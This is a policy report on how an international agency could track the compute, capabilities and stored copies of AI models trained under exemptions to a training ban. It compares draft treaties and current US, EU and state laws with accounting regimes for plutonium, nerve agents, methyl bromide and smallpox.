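# Final reports and custody declarations for AI models trained under an exemption from a training ban

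## Training exemptions and what remains when a run ends

A training exemption permits an AI training run that an international moratorium or a cap on computing power would otherwise forbid. In training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers until together they turn inputs into useful outputs, and a run is one complete training process. If states agreed to ban the largest runs, they would probably still allow a few for medicine or safety research, and each would leave a trained model in storage. An international body (the agency) would grant the exemption, and the developer that received it (the holder) would be responsible for the resulting model. When the run ended, the holder would have to give the agency two documents. The final report would state how much computation the run used and what capabilities the holder measured. The custody declaration would list every stored copy of the model,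 including where it is, who keeps it and what it is for. Later alterations and handovers would require further declarations.

No such agreement is in force, though the idea moved closer to mainstream politics during 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay urging a slowdown, and on the 12th the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Competition, profit and pushback from President Trump stand in the way, according to Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Two weeks later Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the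 United States would hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for incidents, but the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Six American companies have also signed an accord with the White House under which they are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Chinese news site IT之家 described the accord as non-binding in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Three bills under discussion in Congress would let the US government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

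### How a cap on training compute works

A compute cap limits the total arithmetic used to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication, and AI chips perform trillions of them a second. Because the cap applies to the total, a small cluster running for a year can use as many FLOP as a large one running for a week.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants to halt progress towards superhuman AI, has published a full draft treaty built on a cap on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The draft also limits further training of an existing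 model to 10^23 FLOP, a rule aimed mainly at models older than the agreement. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

The drafters say they would prefer to limit what a model can do, but the draft limits training compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. A rule that decides whether a run may start has to rest on something known beforehand. A developer can estimate the compute in advance, and inspectors can check the estimate against physical equipment. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds that software is considerably harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI hardware passes through a few bottlenecks. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines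 TSMC uses. Large data centres are also detectable by their footprint and power draw. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

However, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed cap permits better models every year. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that a compute limit will not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms keep improving. The MIRI draft tries to address this by restricting research as well. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26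 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Other yardsticks are under discussion. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories set common limits using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and usually longest stage of training. Kaplan is sympathetic but notes that loss does not account for the second stage, reinforcement learning, where models learn to write code or solve science problems. Loss also has to be measured on a model that is at least partly trained. Developers can use it to decide when to stop, and researchers can forecast it, but a regulator deciding whether a run may begin would still have little more reliable to go on than a count of operations.

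### Why drafters leave room for exemptions

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, so a flat cap will catch some training runs that threaten nobody, probably including those for self-driving software. The MIRI draft therefore lets its technical body authorise runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities it deems safe, even above the 10^24 threshold.

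Broad restrictions would also forgo benefits, as Finke observes, and the losses would grow with the length of the ban. Scher and colleagues think it might have to last decades. A treaty that held up a promising cancer model for thirty years would have trouble keeping its members.

Safety research has a more specific claim to an exemption. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). Some of that research requires studying large models. How many of them would have to be new is debatable, since by the drafters' count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP already existed in mid-2025, and researchers could do a good deal with those.

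An alternative to exemptions is to raise the cap for everyone once conditions improve, and Finke envisages a series of such increases. An exemption is a smaller concession because it covers only a named holder and a stated purpose, and the agency can attach terms to it.

A purpose describes what the developer intends, but the finished model may be useful for much else. In a hypothetical case, a developer obtains an exemption to train a medical research model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on 6 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The agency authorises up to 3×10^24 FLOP. The main run would use about 2.5×10^24 by the usual rule of thumb, which leaves some room for restarts and later stages of training. The authorised amount is three times the MIRI draft's ban line. It is also what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose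 language model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. Medical writing alone would fall far short of 6 trillion tokens, so much of the training text would probably be general, and the model would learn general abilities along with the medical ones.

Developers would also have a strong incentive to stretch the category. Finke warns that companies with money at stake would work to satisfy any condition for relaxing a cap, whatever its purpose. They would do the same to get exemptions, and many might add a medical component to commercial projects in order to qualify.

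### What is left when the run ends

While the medical model is training, inspectors can visit the 2,000 H100s, which sit at a declared address and draw more than a megawatt. At the efficiency Scher and colleagues assume, the chips would need about two and a half weeks to perform 3×10^24 FLOP. When the run ends, the chips move on to other work, and the agency's concern is then the trained model, which is a file.

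That file holds the weights, the numbers the network learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the model. Stored in a common format that uses two bytes per weight, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit network link, ordinary in a data centre, can transfer it in about two minutes. A copy works exactly as well as the original, and making one leaves the original in place.

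A training run usually leaves more files than the finished weights. Developers save the state of a model at intervals during training so that a crash does not force them to start over. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, often includes extra data for resuming the run, which could bring a checkpoint of the medical model to nearly a terabyte. A checkpoint from the last days of training is, for most purposes, as capable as the finished model, so an agency that asked only about the final weights would overlook it.

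Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. Two H100s have enough memory to hold the model's 140 gigabytes of weights and serve a modest number of users. The MIRI draft requires states to declare and monitor clusters larger than sixteen H100s or their equivalent. A model that took 2,000 chips to train would therefore run on an eighth of the hardware that anyone may keep unmonitored, and compressing the weights would reduce the hardware needed further.

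Scher and colleagues concede that it is not feasible to stop people using models whose weights are already public. They also argue that if a model could cause catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, with more invasive measures than their draft contains. They therefore propose stopping before anyone trains such a model. That is reasonable for a ban, but an exemption partly undermines it by deliberately allowing a model that the ban would otherwise prevent. The remaining protection depends on how well the holder secures the model's weights.

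The model can also change after the run. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually with far less compute than the original run. Fine-tuning the medical model on a billion tokens would take roughly 4×10^20 FLOP, which sixteen H100s could do in about eight hours. That is only 4% of the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft begins to require reports, but a billion tokens is enough to adapt the model to work not mentioned in the application.

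A developer can distill a model without having its weights, by putting questions to it and training a second model on the answers. The second model can acquire much of the first one's skill in the areas the questions covered, though rarely all of it. So a holder might guard every copy of the weights and still pass on much of what the model can do by selling access to it over the internet.

### What the agency would want to know

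Once the medical run is over, the agency has four things to find out, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The authority will want to know how much compute the holder used. The exemption allowed 3×10^24 FLOP, and a holder that used 5×10^24 has broken its terms even if the model turns out to be harmless. This is the easiest of the four questions to answer, because the total is fixed once the run ends. Chip logs, power records and the size of the model all provide evidence of that total.

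The total compute used is a poor guide to what the resulting model can do. If training efficiency kept tripling each year despite restrictions on research, a run of 3×10^24 FLOP would, in a little over three years, produce a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 today. The drafters settled for compute because nobody could test a model before it existed. Once the run ends, anyone with access can test it, so the agency can ask about capability directly. But the holder will usually have run the tests, so it is unclear how far the agency can trust the results.

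A declaration that a model's weights exist in four places means both that there are copies in those places and that there are none elsewhere. Inspectors can visit the four places to confirm that the copies are there, but no number of such visits would show that a fifth copy does not exist. Even a true declaration can become false in the two minutes it takes to copy the weights.

The holder could fine-tune the model, lend it to a hospital group, put it on a cloud company's servers or publish it at any time after the training run ends. The agency would not learn of any of these from a final report and a list of copies filed on the day the run ended, even if the report was accurate and the list complete.

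## What draft treaties and current laws require after training

Two draft treaties and several laws impose duties on developers of large models, but most of those duties apply to the training run or the model's public release. They contain much less on models that a company has trained and is only keeping in storage.

### Reports before a run and tests after it

Article IV of the draft by Scher and colleagues requires a state to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts. The report goes to the agreement's Coalition Technical Body and contains all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff of the technical body get supervised access to the data and can refuse the run if that access is inadequate. Inspectors from the United States and China, present at the site, must then check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list and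 approve the run in writing. The technical body decides beforehand which small changes the developer may make during training, and the developer reports those changes as it makes them.

The technical body would therefore know a great deal about the medical run on its first day. Its compute figure would be only an estimate, though, and the draft does not require anyone to replace it with the actual figure when training ends. If the developer went on to use 5×10^24 FLOP, inspectors monitoring the chips might well notice, but nobody would have had to sign a statement of the total. A signed total is useful partly because investigators can later show that it was false.

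The draft requires the state to give the technical body checkpoints on request, including the final trained model. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, the technical body can pause the run or a whole class of runs. Article XIII also lets it require evaluations of models from declared runs. Its own officials carry out these evaluations at its facilities or in monitored data centres. Other governments may receive a summary of the results, but they cannot access the model unless its owner agrees.

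It is unclear how well Article XIII covers an exempted model. The article applies to models trained "within the limits of Article IV". Article IV includes the exemption paragraph, so a lawyer could argue that an authorised run of 3×10^24 FLOP falls within its limits. But the drafters' commentary describes the evaluations as applying to models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. On that reading, there would be a weaker legal basis for testing exempted models above that range than for testing the smaller models within it. The exemption paragraph does call for oversight by the technical body, but it doesn't define that oversight.

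The tests are also meant only to show whether the agreement's thresholds need to change. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to know how much capability a given amount of compute now produces, and whether new ways of prompting have made an old model better at something. That is a good reason to test the same model again years later, and the draft would permit it. However, the draft defines no consequence for a model that gets a bad result. The power to pause applies to training runs. If the medical model turned out, a month after training, to be good at designing pathogens, the technical body could lower the threshold for future runs, but no article plainly allows it to make the holder lock away or delete the weights. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can restrict a state's AI activities once it finds a violation, but a surprising test result is not a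 violation.

Testing may also create another copy of the model. Inspectors are not allowed to take storage devices or data from the training site, but evaluations may happen at the technical body's facilities, so somebody would have to send the model there. A complete list of stored copies would then have to include the technical body's copy. The draft commits the technical body to robust security practices, but it does not require a record of the models it receives or a date for deleting them.

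Article X would make a custody declaration riskier for the holder. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it receives that bears on compliance, including declarations and registers, without filtering. Neither government would likely accept less. If the holder of the medical model were a German company, for example, a declaration giving the address and keeper of every copy would reach two foreign intelligence communities. The company might reasonably worry that the declaration would be used to plan break-ins.

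### A register for chips but none for weights

The draft's rules for AI chips are much more thorough. Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state must submit a register of its chip clusters larger than sixteen H100s, listing the chips' location, type, quantity, connections and, where available, serial numbers. It must update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving AI chips, even domestically, a state must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the move. A broken chip is treated as working until the technical body has coordinated certification of its destruction, and nobody may salvage or resell its parts without permission. Article VI starts the tracking at the factory, so a chip would have a record from fabrication to destruction.

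Most of a custody declaration could follow the same format, with an entry for each stored copy instead of each chip. The time limits would have to change. Updates every ninety days are reasonable for chips, which need a truck to move and a power supply to run, but the medical model's weights could pass through a dozen computers and be deleted from all of them between two updates. Requiring fourteen days' notice would delay routine work such as moving files off a failing disk. Destruction certificates would also be less useful than they are for chips, because destroying one copy of a file leaves any other copies usable.

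No article creates equivalent duties for weights. The likeliest places to look for them are the articles on research, inspections and withdrawal.

Article IX provides for interviews with AI researchers, checks on where they work, and auditors stationed in high-risk organisations. An auditor might see an engineer copy weights to an outside server, but would have no official list of permitted copies to check it against. The auditors are also there to enforce the ban on certain research, and the draft leaves medical diagnostics and drug discovery unrestricted, so the holder of the medical model might have no auditor.

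Article X protects whistleblowers, including those who report falsified declarations. If the agreement required a list of a model's copies, this would protect an employee who exposed a false one. The examples given of what whistleblowers might reveal are hidden chips, unlawful training runs and banned research. The article also allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. These inspections require credible information about dangerous AI activities, which the draft defines as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating superintelligence. Keeping an undeclared copy of a lawful medical model would not obviously qualify.

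Under Article XV, a state that wants to leave the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, help certify that it will be unable to train or deploy dangerous systems, including systems above the agreement's thresholds. An exempted model is above those thresholds, but the assets the state must surrender or disable are its large chip clusters and other "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The drafters give chip-making equipment as an example of these other assets. A departing state could give up all of these assets and still keep the medical model and small clusters able to run it.

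Under the chip-use monitoring in Article VII, operators of large clusters may have to declare their workloads, and the technical body may rerun some of them to check. This would often show where a large company was running the medical model, but it would miss a copy on two H100s in a hospital and any copy that nobody was running.

The technical body could repair these omissions fairly easily, since it may request any additional documentation relating to a training run and decides which exemptions to grant. It could authorise the medical run on condition that the holder later report the compute total and the stored copies. It is less certain that this condition would still bind the holder five years later, because by then the documents would concern the model more than the run. It would be safer to write the duty into the agreement, or into the annex left for later negotiation.

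Scher and colleagues include something like a final report in an appendix that sketches one possible route to the full agreement. In the second stage of that route, the United States and China exchange confidential disclosures every year on high-consequence AI systems. The disclosures cover each system's purpose and capabilities, the hardware it runs on, and the locations and capacities of data centres. They exclude the weights, which is sensible because a government can learn where a model is without receiving a copy. The articles of the full agreement contain no such exchange.

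### A ban on possession

A treaty could make custody declarations unnecessary by banning possession of the model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed that states prohibit the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, whether civilian or military. The draft has no exemptions, for medicine or anything else, and requires no report at the end of a training run. Training the medical model would be illegal, and so would possessing any copy of it.

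An outright ban simplifies enforcement because an inspector who finds a copy only has to establish which model it is. If a treaty allows exemptions, the same file can be lawful on one server and unlawful on another, so the inspector also needs a record of authorised copies. This is probably the best argument for a custody declaration.

The ban would be harder to apply to existing models above this threshold, since the weights of many are public. Miotti's draft would make possessing these models unlawful too, but it sets out no procedure for declaring or destroying them. Its reporting duty concerns hardware, requiring states to tell international authorities how many advanced chips they have in large concentrations, and where.

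Smaller models would face more duties after training. Anyone developing or using a system between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP would have to show that they were following appropriate safeguards, such as information security requirements, predictions of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. States would also prepare and test emergency plans for halting the spread of a dangerous model. The draft's example is withdrawing access over the internet, which would work only while the developer had the sole copies of the weights.

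### Reporting who possessed the weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, came closer to a custody declaration than the later American rules do. It directed the Commerce Department to collect ongoing reports from companies developing the most powerful models. The companies had to report their training activities and the security around them, who owned and possessed the weights, and the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until the government had written its testing guidance, those results were to cover, among other things, whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws or replicate itself.

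The order required companies to report who possessed the weights, but it did not require a count of copies, a list of checkpoints or advance notice of a transfer. A company with forty copies in six countries, for example, could have reported only that it and one cloud provider held the weights. The order did require continuing reports, so a new holder should eventually have appeared in one.

The reporting duty initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, over 30 times what the medical run may use. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The medical developer's model would have been far above that threshold if it had been trained mainly on gene and protein sequences, but the order would not have covered it if it had been trained mostly on text, even if it had become just as useful to someone designing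 a pathogen.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department finalised the rule. Later policy has shifted its emphasis from AI safety towards security threats such as cyberattacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

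### Duties that begin with release

The European Union asks for the fullest account of what a finished model can do. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories to the code's safety chapter submit a Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time they put a model with "systemic risk" on the market. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries such risk.

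A Model Report describes the model's architecture, capabilities and behavioural tendencies, how the developer trained it, and which versions are in use. The developer must explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and document the evaluations behind that judgement, including any reports from outside evaluators. It must update the report when something undermines that reasoning and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models.

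An agency could borrow much of the Model Report's content for the capability half of a final report. It is less helpful on custody, although under a separate part of the code, signatories keep an internal register of where they store model parameters. The Act requires technical documentation for most general-purpose models, including those below 10^25 FLOP. This documentation must include the compute total, and the AI Office can request it.

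The medical model might fall outside all of this. It is well below the threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and the Act does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If the developer used the model only in its own research, it might have no obligations to the AI Office. If it began selling hospitals access to the model, it would probably have to produce the technical documentation. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to begin enforcing them a year later.

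California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases such a model or a substantially modified version, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and how outside evaluators were involved. These larger developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, every three months by default. This duty is closer to what the agency would need, because it can apply to a model the company has trained but not released.

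SB 53 is weaker on weights. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer, but theft of the weights is itself a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied a model and merely stored it, that provision would not require the developer to tell the state.

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was originally stricter. It required developers to report theft or inadvertent release of weights if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. It also required them to keep records of their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The amended act is due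 to take effect on 1 January 2027.

Neither state requires a list of stored copies, and the medical model is far too small for either law to apply. Congress may also override these laws. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan discussion draft would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

### Government access and company audits

A government can also examine the model itself instead of asking for reports. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for this. According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, developers discuss with federal agencies whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model" and, if it is, give the agencies access for up to 30 days before the planned release. The order required agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities by 1 August, and the director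 of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

The order therefore sorts models by measured capability, which is possible because the models already exist. The medical model could qualify as a covered model despite its modest size if it were good enough at breaking into computers. A biological capability alone would not qualify it because the benchmark measures cyber skills, which is a serious limitation when the model was trained on medicine.

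Developers can still decline. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that the leading companies agreed to the framework at a White House meeting in early August, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) still urged the president to release it. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell whether the companies also agreed to report their compute or where they keep their weights.

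Under earlier arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, access to major new models before and after public release, according to the Congressional Research Service. Access after release would let testers re-examine a model when they had better methods, but it would not show them how many copies existed.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September, which relies on the companies' own controls. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. Developers are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them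 again, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings. A company that followed the accord conscientiously would have much of the evidence for a final report. But the findings go to its own board, and none of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, calls for a compute total or a list of stored copies.

A holder could comply with all of these draft treaties and laws without telling the agency how many copies exist, and usually without notifying it before giving the weights to someone else.

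| Instrument and status | Compute used | Capabilities | Place of weights and checkpoints | Number of copies | Derivative models | Transfers of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, draft treaty, not in force | Estimate before the run | Tests if the technical body requires them | No list; model supplied on request | None | Report before further training above 10^22 FLOP | None |
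| Miotti, draft treaty, not in force | None | None above 10^24 FLOP | None; possession banned | None | None | Banned |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked January 2025 | Training activities, no total specified | Red-team results | Owner, possessor and security measures | None | No separate report | No advance notice |
| EU Model Report, current, under a voluntary code | In separate technical documentation | Detailed account with evaluations | Internal register, outside the Model Report | None | Versions in use and updates | None |
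| California SB 53, in force | None | Summaries of risk assessments from large developers | Security practices only | None | New report on releasing a substantially modified model | None |
| New York RAISE Act, due January 2027 | None | Close to California's | Security practices only | None | Close to California's | None |
| Executive Order 14409, current, voluntary | None published | Government tests of cyber skills | None published | None published | None published | Access before release only |
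| White House accord, current, voluntary | None | Company monitoring and outside audit | None | None | None | None |

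## How older treaties account for dangerous materials held by permission

The AI drafts and laws lack a list of who holds what, but governments have kept such lists for plutonium since the 1970s and later began keeping them for nerve agents, ozone-depleting chemicals and the smallpox virus. In each case a treaty or an international body forbids most uses of the material and lets a few parties keep it, provided they report what they have.

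### Balancing the books on plutonium

Countries that joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons may use plutonium and enriched uranium for power and research. In return, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that none of it goes into bombs. *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the IAEA's template for the agreement each state signs, makes material accounting the main safeguard, supported by seals and cameras.

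The accounts cover one "material balance area" at a time, meaning a plant, or part of one, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. The state first reports all the material it has. It then files an inventory change report for every receipt, shipment or loss, giving the date, the batch, and where the material came from or went. These reports are due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change occurred. From time to time the operator measures what is physically present, and within 30 days of that the state sends a material balance report comparing the result with the accounts.

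The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equation for that comparison:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is the book inventory minus the physical inventory at the end of the period (PE). The book inventory, or the amount that should be there, is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period (PB) plus all increases (X) minus all decreases (Y).

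Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 40 and ships 35. Its book inventory is 105 kilograms. If the staff then measure 104.6, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 0.4 kilograms. This does not necessarily mean theft, because powder sticks to pipes and no scale is perfect. The IAEA's safeguards glossary gives an expected error (one standard deviation) of 0.5% for this kind of plant, which is about half a kilogram here. If someone had also removed 3 kilograms, the MUF would have been 3.4 kilograms, far more than measurement error could plausibly explain.

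The method is weaker at large plants. The expected error for plutonium reprocessing is 1%, so a plant that handled five tonnes in a year would have a standard deviation of 50 kilograms, enough for several bombs. The IAEA's formal conclusion is therefore a statement of how much material is unaccounted for, with the limits of accuracy of that figure.

Countable items are simpler to account for. If a site holds only sealed objects such as fuel assemblies, the glossary says the MUF should be zero and any other figure calls for an investigation. Copies of a model are also countable, so a holder that has listed six copies and can present only five cannot attribute the difference to measurement error.

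A state must also notify the IAEA before it sends nuclear material abroad, normally at least two weeks before anyone prepares the shipment. This rule covers shipments of more than one "effective kilogram", which is a kilogram of plutonium or, for example, 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20%. The notice includes the destination, the dates and the point at which the receiving state becomes responsible. The IAEA may inspect and seal the shipment but may not delay it. Smaller shipments to the same state also require notice if they add up to more than the limit within three months, so a state cannot avoid giving notice by splitting a shipment. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, because anyone can split a 140-gigabyte model file and send the pieces separately.

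Another provision deserves copying almost word for word. It requires the state to report without delay if it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, or if the containment has unexpectedly changed so that unauthorised removal has become possible. Under a similar rule, the holder of the medical model would have to report that a server containing the weights had been open to the internet for a weekend, even without signs of theft.

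### A tonne of permitted nerve agent

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons but lets states keep small amounts of the chemicals on its most restrictive list, Schedule 1, which includes sarin and mustard gas. Its *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows this only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals and protection against chemical weapons. A state may have no more than one tonne at any time and acquire no more than one tonne in a year.

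Most production must take place at a single small facility that the state has approved. No reaction vessel there may exceed 100 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. Other approved sites may each make up to 10 kilograms a year. Laboratories making less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine do not have to declare anything.

This resembles a training exemption in form, since it combines a general ban with named purposes, a cap and an approved place. The reporting is also more detailed than in any of the AI drafts. The state describes a new facility at least 180 days before it opens. Before each year begins, the state forecasts what the facility will make and why. Within 90 days of the year's end, it declares how much of each chemical the facility made, by what method and from which ingredients; how much the facility consumed and for what purpose; and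 who received any shipments. It also declares the amount in store at the end of the year and the largest amount in store at any time during the year.

The last of those figures would be particularly useful for AI models. A company could make forty copies of the medical model in June, delete all but two on 30 December, and truthfully declare two copies the next day. If it also had to declare the most copies it held at any time that year, it could not leave out the forty without lying.

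Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to another member state, and only for the permitted purposes. Both governments must notify the convention's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the chemical on to a third state. For transfers of up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for medical or diagnostic purposes, notice at the time of transfer is enough, presumably because a month was too long to wait for material needed to run a test. Hospitals would want the same concession for the medical model. The agency would have more trouble granting it, because a single copy of a model is the complete model, whereas 5 milligrams is a tiny fraction of the tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals that a state may hold.

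At the smaller approved sites, inspectors also check that quantities are "consistent with needs for the declared purpose". An AI agency with that power could ask a holder with two data centres why it needed nine copies of a model.

### Stocks left over from an exemption

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has the most explicit rules on leftovers. It covers methyl bromide, a gas farmers use to fumigate soil. Developed countries had to stop producing and importing it for most purposes by 2005, and developing countries by 2015, but countries can apply for exemptions for critical uses.

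A country with an exemption for methyl bromide fills in a one-row form, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Reporting accounting framework for critical uses of methyl bromide*. The row starts with the amount the parties exempted and the amount the country produced or imported. The country adds the stock it already had to what it produced or imported to get the amount available, then subtracts what it used, exported and destroyed. The result is the amount on hand at the end of the year, which becomes the opening stock in the next year's row. UNEP's *Reporting accounting framework for essential uses other than laboratory and analytical applications* does the same for exemptions covering other ozone-depleting substances.

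The protocol's expert panel, TEAP, published some of the completed figures in *MBTOC Interim CUN Recommendations* (2024). In 2005, Canada had permission for 61.792 tonnes, acquired 48.858, used 45.146 and had 3.712 left, which is exactly the amount acquired minus the amount used. Japan's figures also balance exactly. The European Union reported about 0.4 tonnes less at the end of the year than its supply minus its use, but exports or destruction, which the published summary leaves out, could explain the difference.

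Leftover stock reduces the amount allowed under the next exemption. UNEP's *Decision XXXVI/8* allowed Canada 2.85 tonnes for strawberry plants in 2025, "minus available stocks". That was the year's only critical-use exemption, and Canada had submitted its accounts by August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). An AI agency could apply the same principle by refusing a new training run if a model from an earlier exemption would serve the same purpose.

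However, the form has missed most of the methyl bromide in storage. The United States reported 443 tonnes on hand at the end of 2005, but American companies held 9,974 tonnes that year, according to a US Environmental Protection Agency figure that TEAP quotes. The form tracked what the country had acquired under its exemption, and most of the rest presumably dated from before the ban. TEAP thinks about 1,000 tonnes may still be unreported worldwide. It says only countries applying for exemptions have to report stocks, and it does not know what happened to the stocks that former applicants once declared.

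Under a similar rule for AI, regulators could lose track of a holder that kept its first model's weights but never applied for a second exemption. The duty to report would have to last for as long as the holder has any copy of the weights.

### Smallpox in two laboratories

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, but laboratories still keep frozen samples of variola, the virus that causes it. Between 1977 and the end of 1983, the number of laboratories known to hold it fell to two, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). These were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow, whose collection moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia. The WHO has an inventory of the samples at each site. In the late 1990s there were about 450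 in Atlanta and 120 at VECTOR, and the records of where they came from varied in quality.

A 2007 World Health Assembly resolution calls for each laboratory to be inspected every two years and for the reports to be open to the public after security redactions, according to one of the WHO's inspection reports. Inspectors found nothing that needed immediate correction on their latest visit to the CDC, in April and May 2026 (WHO, 2026). Inspections have fallen behind schedule in the past. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, probably in part because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

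The WHO has also regulated pieces of the virus. Under rules from 1994, the two repositories kept a register of cloned fragments of variola DNA, with the genetic sequence of each. They could send fragments to other laboratories, but the recipient could not pass them on or insert them into related viruses. No other laboratory could hold more than 20% of the genome at a time. The WHO has since updated these rules, according to its *Preparedness in the event of a smallpox outbreak* (2017).

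In October 2014, the WHO's advisory committee heard that undeclared vials of live smallpox virus had been found in the United States that year, and that a search of government laboratories had followed. Inspections of the two official repositories, however frequent, could not have found these vials because they were stored elsewhere.

### Why copying defeats a balance

A material balance works because matter is conserved. If a thief takes 3 kilograms of plutonium from a plant, the closing inventory falls by 3 kilograms and the material unaccounted for (MUF) rises by the same amount.

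Suppose the holder of the medical model starts a quarter with four copies, makes two more and deletes one, so the book inventory is five. An engineer copies the weights from a server to a portable drive and takes it home. Inspectors count five copies and calculate a MUF of zero, as they would have if the engineer had done nothing.

The equation still holds, in a sense. The engineer added one to X by making the extra copy and one to Y by taking it away. Neither change was recorded, but the two cancel out. A thief at a nuclear plant cannot hide a theft this way, because nobody can quickly make 3 kilograms of plutonium to replace what is missing.

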